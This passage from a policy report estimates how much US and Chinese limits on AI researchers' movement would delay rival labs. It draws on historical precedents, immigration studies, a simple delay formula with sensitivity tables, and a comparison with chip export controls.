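Chinese chipmaking continued to advance. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had begun making chips with a 7-nanometre process before the rule. In August 2023 Huawei put a 7-nanometre SMIC processor into a popular phone, about five years after Apple first sold phones with 7-nanometre chips from the Taiwanese company TSMC. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that another Huawei phone had a chip made with a newer SMIC process. This process was close to 5 nanometres but inferior to the one TSMC had used for Apple in 2020, so SMIC was still at least five years behind.

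Yangtze Memory also recovered, from a worse shock. In December 2022 the United States put it on a trade blacklist, and it reportedly cut up to a tenth of its staff soon afterwards. By early 2025 TechInsights had found a Yangtze Memory chip with about 270 layers, which put the company close to the world's leading memory producers.

#### People or machines?

SMIC's lasting handicap is that it lacks ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government had kept them out of China since 2019, three years before the rule on American staff. Without them, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which costs more and spoils more chips. It would still have this problem if every American engineer returned.

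The rule on staff probably did most harm in the first few months, when plants suddenly lost the people who maintained their machines. The affected plants may have lost some months of work, but this is a guess. Nobody can measure the effect separately, because the same plants were also losing access to parts and new equipment. Yangtze Memory's job cuts came after both rules and the blacklisting. The loss of American staff was probably not crippling by itself, since Chinese companies introduced better chips within two or three years.

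People may matter more for the machines China is still trying to build. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generates extreme ultraviolet light. The prototype had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought that might take until 2030. Stopping those engineers from joining might have delayed the prototype by years, but the American rule could not have stopped anyone without American citizenship or residency.

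This case is the closest of the five to restricting the movement of AI researchers, because it involves the same two countries and another fast-changing technology. But a chip plant depends much more on visiting engineers than an AI lab does. No American company has to send staff to Hangzhou to keep DeepSeek's training software running, so a sudden withdrawal of American staff would disrupt a Chinese AI lab less than it disrupted Yangtze Memory.

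### Where AI differs

These restrictions affected only new knowledge, not what the other side already had. Penney kept what he had learned at Los Alamos, and scientists went on citing prewar papers from enemy countries. The effect of the restrictions therefore depended on how quickly the old knowledge went out of date, which took many years for an atomic bomb. At the pace estimated earlier for AI methods, a lab that learned nothing new for two years would need more than ten times as much compute as one that kept up. Complete isolation would therefore hurt a Chinese lab much sooner than it hurt Britain, unless the lab found better methods itself.

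A restriction also protects less when a field changes faster. The plutonium know-how that the United States withheld in 1946 was still useful in 1952, but an AI control that takes a year to write and enforce could protect methods that are no longer useful.

Isolation is also much harder to achieve now, because Chinese labs can download American research and query American models. German chemists and Soviet physicists had no such access. But if the best research matters as much in AI as it did during the boycott, the few people who know what American labs keep secret could be worth more to a rival than the huge amount of open research suggests.

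Compute plays the same role in AI as plutonium and ASML's machines did in the earlier cases. The Soviet Union overtook Britain by putting more resources into its bomb, and SMIC is still behind mainly because it can't buy the right equipment. This suggests that losing a few experts would delay a Chinese lab less than losing chips would. The comparison is imperfect, because an expert who knows better training methods can partly make up for an AI lab's shortage of chips, while no amount of skill could have replaced the plutonium in Britain's bomb.

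## What do controls cost the country that imposes them?

A country that limits the movement of researchers may lose people its own labs need. The United States has more to lose than China, because most leading AI researchers working in the United States started out in other countries. The Economist looked at almost 4,000 researchers with papers at the December 2025 NeurIPS conference. Among those at American institutions, about 35 percent had a first degree from China and about as many had one from the United States, so roughly two thirds had started at foreign universities. The share born abroad is probably higher, since some immigrants arrive early enough to go to college in America.

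The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers more than 10,000 authors from the same conference and reports that the Chinese share of AI researchers in the United States has risen by four percentage points since 2022. If the starting point was the Paulson Institute's 38 percent, the share is now about 42 percent. The two counts differ on whether the share has risen or fallen since 2022, but Chinese graduates make up more than a third of the group in both.

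Staff at frontier labs publish less than academics, so conference papers are an imperfect guide to who works there. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though the list includes marketing and design staff. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that people without US citizenship earned nearly half of the AI-related doctorates at American universities.

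China hardly depends on foreign researchers. The Carnegie Endowment found one researcher of American origin in China for every 30 of Chinese origin in the United States. China also has 51,000 active AI researchers, compared with 14,000 in the United States, according to figures in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). China's rules harm the country mainly through their effects on Chinese researchers.

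### Losing a researcher, and giving one to the rival

When the United States turns away a Chinese researcher, an American lab loses a recruit and a Chinese lab may gain one. The American loss is how much more that person would have contributed than whoever gets the job instead. It may be tiny for an ordinary engineer at a company with thousands of applicants, and large for one of the few people who know how to rescue a failing training run. China's gain depends on where the researcher goes next, and a move to London or Toronto doesn't help China.

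The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in US foreign policy, argues that a country benefits from skills only if its institutions can turn them into knowledge and products. The United States has stronger labs, so it could lose more than China gains.

A rule can also deter people it doesn't cover. A student who sees friends wait a year for their visas may never apply, and so won't appear in any count of refusals. To measure this effect, economists have to compare the people who came with those who would probably have come without the rule.

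### The quotas of the 1920s

Congress set immigration quotas in 1921 and 1924 to keep out poor migrants from eastern and southern Europe, but it exempted professors and students. *Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) uses the biographies of 82,094 scientists to examine how the quotas still affected American science.

Until 1924, scientists from eastern and southern Europe arrived in the United States in similar numbers to those from the north and west. Afterwards their numbers fell, while arrivals from the north and west kept growing. If the old ratio had held, another 1,164 eastern and southern European scientists would have joined American science by 1956, or about 38 a year. That may be an overestimate, because Moser and colleagues compared them with arrivals from the north and west, whose numbers rose when many Jewish scientists fled Nazi Germany.

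They then compared patents in 332 fields of physical science where researchers in eastern and southern Europe had been active before the quotas with patents in 314 other fields, using this equation:

ln(patents) = β × (1 for an affected field after 1924, otherwise 0) + field + year

The field and year terms account for lasting differences in patenting between fields and for yearly changes common to all fields. The estimate of β was −0.346. Since e^−0.346 is about 0.71, scientists in the United States patented 29 percent less in the affected fields than they would have if those fields had kept pace with the rest. Canada had no such quotas and saw no similar decline, so the American decline was probably not due only to a lack of new ideas in those fields.

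The missing scientists' own patents made up only about 6 percent of the loss. Most of it came from American-born scientists. Fewer of them worked in the affected fields, and those who did patented about half as much. One likely reason is that they had lost potential collaborators. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, for example, could not get back into the United States between 1954 and 1963. American scientists made up 60 percent of his main co-authors before that period, but only 24 percent of the new ones he gained during it.

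Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) found that patenting fell by 11 percent among inventors exposed to the drop in immigration, and that firms dependent on large factories suffered more. Part of the damage came from these firms losing ordinary workers rather than scientists, and that loss has no real parallel in an AI lab.

The United States relies far more on Chinese AI researchers today than it did on scientists born in eastern and southern Europe, who made up only 2.5 percent of the 1956 total. A similar fall in arrivals could therefore do more harm now. But the decline in patents took about six years to become clear, so a visa rule could weaken American AI in the 2030s without changing which country leads in 2027.

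A hostile immigration policy may harm a country mainly by reducing the number of people who arrive, since most of those already there have stayed. Moser and colleagues traced scientists from eastern and southern Europe who were working in the United States in 1921, and found that 95 percent remained for life. Similarly, 87 of 100 Chinese AI researchers were still at American institutions after six years.

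### Hiring abroad instead

A company that can't bring a specialist to the United States may hire one in another country. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) measures how often American multinationals do this when the government refuses them H-1B visas.

Glennon measured how many people each company wanted but could not get by comparing its requests with the visas it received. A company first files requests with the Labor Department, which does not limit how many it can file. It then needs visas, which Congress caps. Glennon used the sharp cut in the cap in 2004 and the lotteries that the government held in years of high demand. A company that lost an unusually large share of its applications in a lottery did so by chance, so if it then hired more people abroad, the refusals were probably the cause.

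The average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad in response to each visa refusal, and the most international companies hired 0.9. Most of the new jobs were in China, India and Canada, and companies that did a lot of research responded most strongly. Microsoft opened an office in Vancouver in 2007 after trouble getting visas.

Frontier labs would be unlikely to send this work to China, since they are trying to keep their methods away from Chinese competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London and Zurich, where they could employ someone without an American visa, so the lab would keep the researcher and China would gain nobody. A start-up whose only office is in San Francisco would lose the hire. The best-known researchers can apply for an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no cap, so H-1B refusals matter more for younger researchers who are not yet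 well known.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage under which it also prosecuted academics for hiding Chinese funding. Many of the cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities and found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Related work found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, and that two thirds of those who left went to China. *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. It also found that the productivity of ethnically Chinese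 scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent.

The prosecutions can't explain all of this, because the trade war began in the same year, the pandemic followed, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs. The prosecutions also mostly affected university scientists who needed federal grants. An engineer at Google doesn't apply for those grants and is probably less likely to leave because of the prosecutions. But AI labs recruit from the same universities, so fewer doctoral students in 2019 meant fewer candidates a few years later. Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reports that immigration lawyers and activists believe the US government is again targeting Chinese scientists more often.

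### What has changed since 2025

Purdue University in Indiana is the clearest recent case of lost recruits. According to The Economist, it withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. No visa officer had refused these students. The Institute of International Education found that new foreign enrollment at American universities fell 17 percent in the autumn of 2025. That figure covers all subjects and countries of origin, so the fall in AI could be larger or smaller.

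More Chinese researchers are also staying at home. Among NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China, the share working there rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the causes are probably jobs in China's booming AI industry and tighter American visa rules, but its data can't show how much each contributed. The share had already risen steeply between 2019 and 2022, so the visa policies of 2025 can't be the main cause.

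Returns have also become more common. In 2019, 12 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had gone back to China. By 2025, 28 percent had. This is consistent with 87 of 100 staying, because those researchers had settled in America by 2019, while the 2025 authors include many recent graduates and people who studied in other countries. Early-career returnees told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and family had outweighed the long hours and fierce competition in China. Better American visa rules would not change most of those reasons.

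Hostility can also drive a researcher from one company to another without any loss to the country. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's leaders had publicly called China a serious security threat. (He is not the Yao Shunyu who became Tencent's chief scientist.) It also reports that many Chinese researchers in the United States are afraid to travel because officials might not let them back in.

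The effect that Glennon measured is predicted for frontier labs but has not yet been observed there. These labs have opened many foreign offices, but largely to serve customers and hire local people, and none is known to have moved a research team because of a refused visa. That could change if hiring from abroad stays expensive. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas.

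### What Beijing's rules could cost China

Most of the costs of China's exit controls are still predictions, because the strictest rules date from 2026:

| Possible cost | What has happened so far | What is still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lose touch with foreign colleagues | Leading staff reportedly need permission to travel | Their research will suffer |
| Founders set up abroad | Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 | More founders will leave China before they become important |
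| Researchers leave early | Nobody has measured a rise in departures | Students and junior engineers will go before the rules reach them |
| Foreigners and returnees stay away | China was already finding it hard to recruit foreigners | Exit bans will put more people off |

Manus, the best example of founders leaving China, moved to Singapore soon after taking American investment and before Beijing introduced its approval requirement, so the exit controls can't have caused the move. Beijing's later actions against both Manus's chief executive and its sale to Meta may matter more, because another founder could conclude that it's safer to start a company in Singapore than to move one there after two years.

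More researchers have been staying in China recently, contrary to the prediction that they will leave early. But the newest data is from 2025, and a student who goes abroad in 2026 to avoid the restrictions may not appear in such a count for several years. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Li instead thinks leading researchers and founders may still be able to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers move less. Beijing's travel rules do the opposite, since they restrict leading staff and leave most junior staff free to go.

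The evidence on whether losing contact with foreign researchers makes scientists less productive is mixed. Scientists published much less when the First World War and the later boycott cut them off from foreign research. But Flynn and colleagues found that as US-China relations worsened, researchers in China cited American work much less, yet their average productivity did not fall. They could still read that work, and many had good colleagues nearby. DeepSeek's engineers are in a similar position, although they miss conferences, where people share things they don't publish.

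China could lose more from returnees who decide to stay abroad. It has used money as well as good jobs to attract them. The government's Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) also describes a new visa for scientists. A researcher in California considering such an offer now has to ask whether they would need permission to leave again if they succeeded in China. If that puts off even one person like Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, the loss to China could outweigh the value of the secrets the rule protects.

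### The case for narrow rules

Supporters of restrictions can accept most of this evidence and still argue that it doesn't apply to narrower rules. Visa quotas and broad investigations affect thousands of people who know nothing secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) for strict vetting, security clearances and compartmentalized information for people who work on the most important methods. He thought stealing those methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. If he is right, one leak could do the country more harm than turning away many researchers.

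The Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek supports part of this argument. The 80 authors with American experience average 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. Even among the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States, most went back. But a study of DeepSeek's authors is bound to find many returnees. Most had also been at universities, where a rule for people with access to lab secrets would not have applied.

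One departing researcher probably couldn't give a rival as much as Aschenbrenner suggests. Mertens and colleagues estimate that all of OpenAI's own know-how was equivalent to about a tenfold advantage in compute over a small developer, and one person knows only part of it. Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger for a single discovery that changes how everyone trains models, such as the method behind o1, because a few sentences could be enough to point a rival in the right direction.

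A rule's effect depends heavily on how many people it covers. Take the earlier hypothetical of 2,000 Chinese researchers at the leading American labs, of whom about 13 a year leave for Chinese companies. A rule that covered all 2,000 and stopped 31 percent of those moves, the highest estimate for non-competes, would keep about four people a year from leaving. If it offended one in 500 of the others enough to make them leave for China, it would gain nothing. A rule covering only the 100 with the most valuable knowledge would offend far fewer people, but at the same rates it would stop only about one departure every five years.

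#### How narrow rules have worked in practice

Narrowly written rules have often affected many more people than they covered. The 1920s quotas are the best-measured example. The law exempted professors and students, but Moser and colleagues estimate that American universities lost 122 professors and that 670 future scientists never came as students. About two thirds of the missing scientists would have qualified for an exemption. They may have feared that officials would turn them away, or felt unwelcome in a country that had declared their nationality undesirable.

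CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2021 that Proclamation 10043, despite its military focus, would block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of those starting graduate degrees in science and technology. The China Initiative was meant to catch spies, but MIT Technology Review found that only 19 of the 77 cases it identified included a charge of economic espionage or stealing trade secrets. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was about foreign military intelligence, but every customer ended up losing access. China's approval rules first covered leading staff and now also cover the families of some executives.

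Officials tend to widen such rules because they can't tell in advance who will leak. CSET's *Misguided immigration policies endangering America’s AI edge* accepts that foreign visitors sometimes steal technology, but doubts that tougher vetting can identify the few who do. Officials will probably also get more blame for letting in one spy than for turning away ten honest engineers.

Rules based on a person's job have a better record than rules based on nationality. OpenAI's secrecy rules for o1 applied to American and Chinese engineers alike, and they caused no known exodus. Google DeepMind's non-competes in Britain also depend on the job. Such rules still do some harm, since engineers who can't discuss their work with colleagues will repeat some of each other's mistakes. But they don't give anyone reason to think a whole nationality is under suspicion.

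### Keeping people by making them want to stay

A government can also try to keep researchers by making it easier for them to settle. In *The impact of permanent residency delays for STEM PhDs*, Kahn and MacGarvie (2020) found that the share of Chinese graduates of American doctoral programmes who stayed in the country fell by 2.4 percentage points for each year they had to wait for permanent residence. By that estimate, removing a three-year wait would keep about seven more of every hundred Chinese graduates. About 17 in a hundred recent Chinese graduates leave within five years, so this would prevent roughly two fifths of those departures.

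That is more than even the highest estimate of what non-competes achieved, and it should attract newcomers instead of deterring them. The comparison is rough because the study covers all of science and engineering and Chinese salaries have risen since. Other measures could help too. Sheehan and Zhuang recommend research grants and more certainty about visas. 凤凰网 reports that Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie count, wants Washington to withdraw Proclamation 10043.

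Acting early may be important. In Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET warned that even a temporary rise in other countries' appeal could have lasting effects. Students often go where earlier students from their university went, so a programme that loses several years of Chinese applicants may struggle to attract later ones.

But permanent residence doesn't stop anyone from leaving. It even exempts people from the deemed export rule, so they can learn more before they go. It would also do little to keep someone like Tencent's Yao Shunyu. To keep such a person, an American lab would have to offer a job as good as the one in China. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip firms are already giving engineers shares to keep them.

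## How many months could controls buy?

Nobody has measured how long limits on researchers delay a rival, but a rough estimate needs only five numbers. Chinese labs are about seven months behind American ones, taking Epoch AI's average since 2023. If they learned nothing from American labs they would be further behind, and the difference is the time that American know-how saves them. People carry only part of that know-how. A control stops only some of those people, and the labs will replace part of what they lose in other ways. As a formula:

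delay = (T − L) × s × c × (1 − r)

T is the lag without inflow, or how far behind Chinese labs would be if no knowledge reached them from American labs. L is the present lag, s is the share of the inflow that people carry, c is the fraction of that share a control stops, and r is the fraction of the loss that other channels make up. The formula is this report's own illustration, and every input except L is a guess informed by the evidence in earlier sections.

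In the middle case, Chinese labs would be 24 months behind on their own instead of 7, so American know-how saves them 17 months. If people carry a fifth of that know-how, they account for 3.4 of those months. A control that stops half of the movement would remove 1.7 months of that saving, but the labs would recover half of the loss through papers, distillation and their own research. The resulting delay is 0.85 months, or about 26 days.

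| Case | T | s | c | r | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 months | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.045 months (about a day) |
| Middle | 24 months | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 months |
| High | 36 months | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 months |

The high case is about 165 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of four. The high case requires all four guesses to be at their upper end, which is more likely than it sounds because the guesses are related. If much of the important know-how is hard to write down, people carry more of it and other channels replace less of it.

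### What could push the numbers up or down

#### The lag without inflow

The best support for a T of three years is old. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese labs could already read American papers then, and might have been further behind without them. But the experts' estimate may have been too high, as the widest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 is 14 months.

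America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* also argues for a high T. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. The institute thinks this pattern fits a cycle of distilling each new American model better than it fits independent invention, and argues that without distillation the American lead might be far larger than seven months. But a steady lag would also appear if Chinese labs learned from American ones by some other route, or if their own research were as fast as American research. In the last case, T would equal L, and no control on knowledge could delay them.

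Chinese labs use limited resources well, which suggests a lower T. Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* describes Kimi K3 as the work of a lab that is good at scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and architecture, with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic. A lab like that probably wouldn't be three years behind on its own, though some of those ingredients are known only because American labs used them first.

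T also has to be given for a particular date, because an isolated follower with slower research keeps falling further behind. In the invented example from the first section, its lag reached 13 months after one year and 20 after two. A T of 24 months therefore describes labs isolated for two or three years, and a government that wants results sooner should assume a lower T.

#### The share that people carry

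Experts who list the reasons for Chinese progress tend to give job moves a small role or none. Chan thinks Chinese labs have stayed close through more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation and "other factors". Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that several things matter at least as much as distillation. She named genuine Chinese innovation first, but also said that American companies were exposed to hackers and insiders. Neither estimated how much each factor contributed. Few senior staff have moved to China, and DeepSeek's team trained largely in China, which also suggests that s is low.

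For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND consulted 20 experts, who were most concerned about leaks through people. The experts rated the risk from former employees as serious even when the adversary is an amateur with a few days and $1,000. Participants also said some of the most valuable ideas, such as the attention mechanism in the transformer, are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

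If that is right, s could be 0.4 or more. But c would then be lower, because much of the knowledge would pass between people who never change jobs, through channels that visa rules can't block, such as phone calls between former classmates.

#### The fraction that a control stops

Non-competes prevented between a tenth and a third of job moves in the American studies, so the low case uses 0.3. Non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law do even less to stop general skills from spreading, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also argues.

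A c of 0.8 would require something like China's approval rules, which have no American equivalent. American controls also can only stop movement that Beijing still allows.

#### The part that other channels replace

Chinese labs have shown they can replace one scarce input with another. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) reports that wider use of distillation could weaken American chip controls, because developers can build on the abilities of American models. A lab that can't hire an American-trained engineer could likewise ask an American model for help, or have its own staff spend longer on the problem.

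Distillation may be getting harder. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures against it have slowed Chinese labs, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a joint crackdown by the American government and American labs on tactics that Chinese labs have long relied on. If distillation stops working well, r falls, and a limit on researchers would cause a longer delay than in 2025. In the middle case, a fall in r from 0.5 to 0.2 would lengthen the delay from 0.85 to 1.36 months.

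#### Which guess matters most

Changing one input of the middle case at a time shows how much depends on each guess:

| Input | Delay with its low-case value | Delay with its high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| T (12 or 36 months) | 0.25 months | 1.45 months |
| s (0.1 or 0.4) | 0.43 months | 1.7 months |
| c (0.3 or 0.8) | 0.51 months | 1.36 months |
| r (0.7 or 0.2) | 0.51 months | 1.36 months |

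T and s matter most and have the thinnest evidence. Varying T changes the estimate by the largest factor, nearly six, while a high s adds the most time. L hardly matters. With a present lag of five months instead of seven, the middle case gives 0.95 months.

No single change to the middle case raises the delay above two months. Even a perfect control, with c at 1 and r at 0, would delay Chinese labs by only 3.4 months if T is 24 and s is 0.2. A government that expects a longer delay has to believe that Chinese labs could make little progress without American know-how, or that people carry far more than a fifth of it.

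### Where the formula may mislead

#### Channels may multiply

The formula adds the channels together, which assumes that papers help a lab just as much after it has lost its experienced people. That assumption may be wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, and the same is probably true of a published one.

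Suppose instead that what a lab learns depends on the product of the two:

learning = (other channels)^0.8 × (people)^0.2

Stopping half of the people would then reduce learning by 13 percent, compared with 10 percent if the channels add up. Stopping nine tenths would reduce it by 37 percent instead of 18, and stopping everyone would end it instead of reducing it by 20 percent. So the simple formula is close enough for a leaky control, but could badly underestimate the effect of one that is almost complete.

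Chinese labs are unlikely to come near that point. They already employ many people who know how to turn a paper into a working model, including some who trained in America, and a new rule would not remove them.

#### Know-how that has already arrived

Like the American law of 1946, a new control can't take back what people have already learned, so the delay starts near zero and grows as that knowledge goes out of date. How quickly that happens varies widely by method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years.

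#### A follower that falls back has more to copy

The formula also leaves out the catching up in Gan's model, where a follower learns more from the leader as the gap widens. Let x stand for s × c × (1 − r), the share of the inflow that a control removes for good. If the follower picks up a fixed share of the gap each month, and the control reduces that share by x, the lag settles at L ÷ (1 − x). The delay is then

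L × x ÷ (1 − x)

and T drops out altogether. With the same guesses as before, the results are mostly smaller:

| Case | x | Simple formula | Catching-up model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.009 | about a day | about two days |
| Middle | 0.05 | 0.85 months | 0.37 months |
| High | 0.256 | 7.4 months | 2.4 months |

The high case falls by two thirds. This model could overestimate the follower's ability to catch up, since a lab that falls far enough behind may no longer be able to use what it sees. Scientists whom the First World War cut off from foreign research had not recovered by 1930. But Chinese labs are only a few months behind and can watch every American product launch, so some catching up seems likely. The simple formula's high case therefore looks more like an upper limit than a serious forecast.

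In both calculations, as in the first section's example, the delay does not grow over time. If a control delays Chinese labs by 0.85 months, the delay is still 0.85 months after ten years, and the labs can gradually make it up if the government lifts the control.

### What is left after the cost

Any delay to American labs grows the longer a control lasts. If losing researchers slowed them by 5 percent for two years, they would lose 0.05 × 24, or 1.2 months, which is more than the 0.85 months gained in the middle case. At that rate, the loss would exceed the gain after 17 months.

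Over two years, a control in the middle case would be worth having only if it slowed American labs by less than about 3.5 percent. In the low case the threshold is 0.2 percent, which almost any visa rule could exceed. In the high case it is 31 percent.

More than a third of leading AI researchers at American institutions have a first degree from China, so losing one in seven of them would shrink the whole group by about 5 percent. Progress would probably slow by less than 5 percent, because labs also depend on chips and could replace some of the people who left. It would slow by more if the best researchers left first, as they might, since they have the most offers. A rule for a hundred people with access to the most valuable secrets would slow progress by far less than 5 percent, but it would also leave most movement unrestricted.

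The 1.2 months is how much later American labs would reach each new level. Their lead would shrink by less than that, because a slower leader also gives its follower less to copy. Suppose, using the invented numbers from the first section, that a leader works at 95 percent of its normal pace for two years. It would end up 1.2 steps short of where it would otherwise have been, where a step is a month of normal progress. Its follower would end up about three quarters of a step short, so the gap would shrink by less than half a step.

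Whether controls are worthwhile in the middle case depends on what the government wants. If it only wants to stay ahead of China, 0.85 months may still be a small net gain. If it also wants better models sooner, for example to find software flaws before attackers do, it loses the whole 1.2 months and is worse off.

### Do China's exit controls slow American labs?

Beijing's exit rules probably slow American labs, but only by days. American labs learn from Chinese ones mainly through papers and open weights, which the rules don't restrict. The rules can deprive American labs of recruits. A double-digit percentage of researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but most Chinese researchers in America came as students or from universities, not from senior jobs at Alibaba or DeepSeek.

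Suppose the leading American labs together employ 6,000 researchers and would have hired 30 people a year from the group that now needs permission to leave. After two years they would have 60 fewer researchers than otherwise, a shortage of 1 percent, and the average shortage over the period would be half a percent. If progress slowed in proportion, the labs would lose 0.12 months, or just under four days. Thirty a year is probably too high, given how few people have made that move.

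The effect would be much larger if Beijing stopped students from going abroad, because most of the Chinese staff at American labs first left China as students. Beijing has not published any rule that stops students from leaving.

Beijing's rules may delay its own labs by more, without Washington having to act or lose any researchers. If the rules stop 30 percent of the movement that carries American know-how to China, including short visits and conferences, the delay would be about half a month, using middle values for the other inputs.

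### How chip controls compare

American chip controls are a useful comparison, because Chinese companies have started to say how long they expect the controls to delay them. A new Commerce Department rule that targets chips Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on November 19, 2026. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), supplying advanced American chips to a data centre outside the United States now requires a licence if the centre offers companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips in 2024, and today's largest models need far more computing power. KIberblick adds that Nvidia chips rented abroad had been crucial to Kimi K3.

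Three companies now expect delays, or have told people close to them that they do:

| Company | Expected delay | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Six months or more between major models on top of the usual six, which would push Kimi K4 to mid-2027 | Losing all computing power abroad |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 moves from November to the end of the year, or to early 2027 or later | Safeguards against distillation so far, then the new chip rule |
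| Tencent | Its next model will be late, by an unstated amount | Chip controls, according to an analyst |

The Moonshot and Z.ai figures come from unnamed insiders quoted by The Business Times and KIberblick. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports the Tencent delay and the view of Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research. It also reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028.

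If Moonshot is right, losing foreign chips would delay Kimi K4 by at least six months, about seven times the middle estimate for controls on researchers. Moonshot's average lag would rise by only about three months, but that is still more than three times that estimate. Both figures are forecasts for one company, which may find other chips, and its Chinese rivals could keep China's overall lag lower.

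#### Chinese labs replace chips too

While its larger model was late, Z.ai released a smaller one, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, Z.ai has made up for part of its chip shortage with better methods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts more of this, because progress depends less and less on computing power alone. It adds that widespread smuggling makes chip controls hard to enforce.

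The record since 2022 is also mixed. The first major controls on advanced AI chips came in October of that year. According to GovConWire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China’s AI Push*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the chip shortage has discouraged many Chinese companies from attempting the most advanced models. Yet the American lead on Epoch AI's index shrank between 2023 and early 2025. It might have shrunk faster without the controls, so the index can't show how many months of delay they caused.

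Chan expects the effect to weaken over time. He thinks chip controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also pushed Beijing to build its own chip industry. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had 90 percent or more of that market before 2023. By contrast, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in the Council's interview that China is becoming more dependent on American technology. He also argues that cutting off computing power is the best answer even to distillation, because copied answers replace only part of the training process.

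Controls on chipmaking machines seem to last longest, since SMIC still has none of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Without the Dutch ban, China would probably have bought many of them since 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. An experienced researcher is much easier to replace than one of these machines, which cost over $100 million each and are made by only one company.

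### What better secrecy might buy

No expert seems to have published an estimate of how many months limits on researchers alone would delay a rival. The closest is Aschenbrenner's estimate, in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness, of the value of protecting American labs' secrets by every available means. He considered it equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power, compared with perhaps three times for the chip controls of the day.

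He reasons that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. American labs used to publish these improvements but have largely stopped. If they kept several years of improvements secret, Chinese labs would need 10 or 100 times as many chips for the same model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give figures that allow a rough conversion into time. Algorithms become about three times more efficient each year and the computing power used to train the best models grows about fivefold, so the two together improve by a factor of 15. An advantage of a factor of k is then worth 12 × ln k ÷ ln 15 months of progress at the frontier:

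| Advantage in computing power | Months of progress |
|---|---|
| 3 times (Aschenbrenner's figure for chip controls) | about 5 |
| 10 times | about 10 |
| 100 times | about 20 |

That fits how Aschenbrenner describes the stakes. He says a lead of one to two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, but a lead of one to two months would not.

#### Has the estimate held up?

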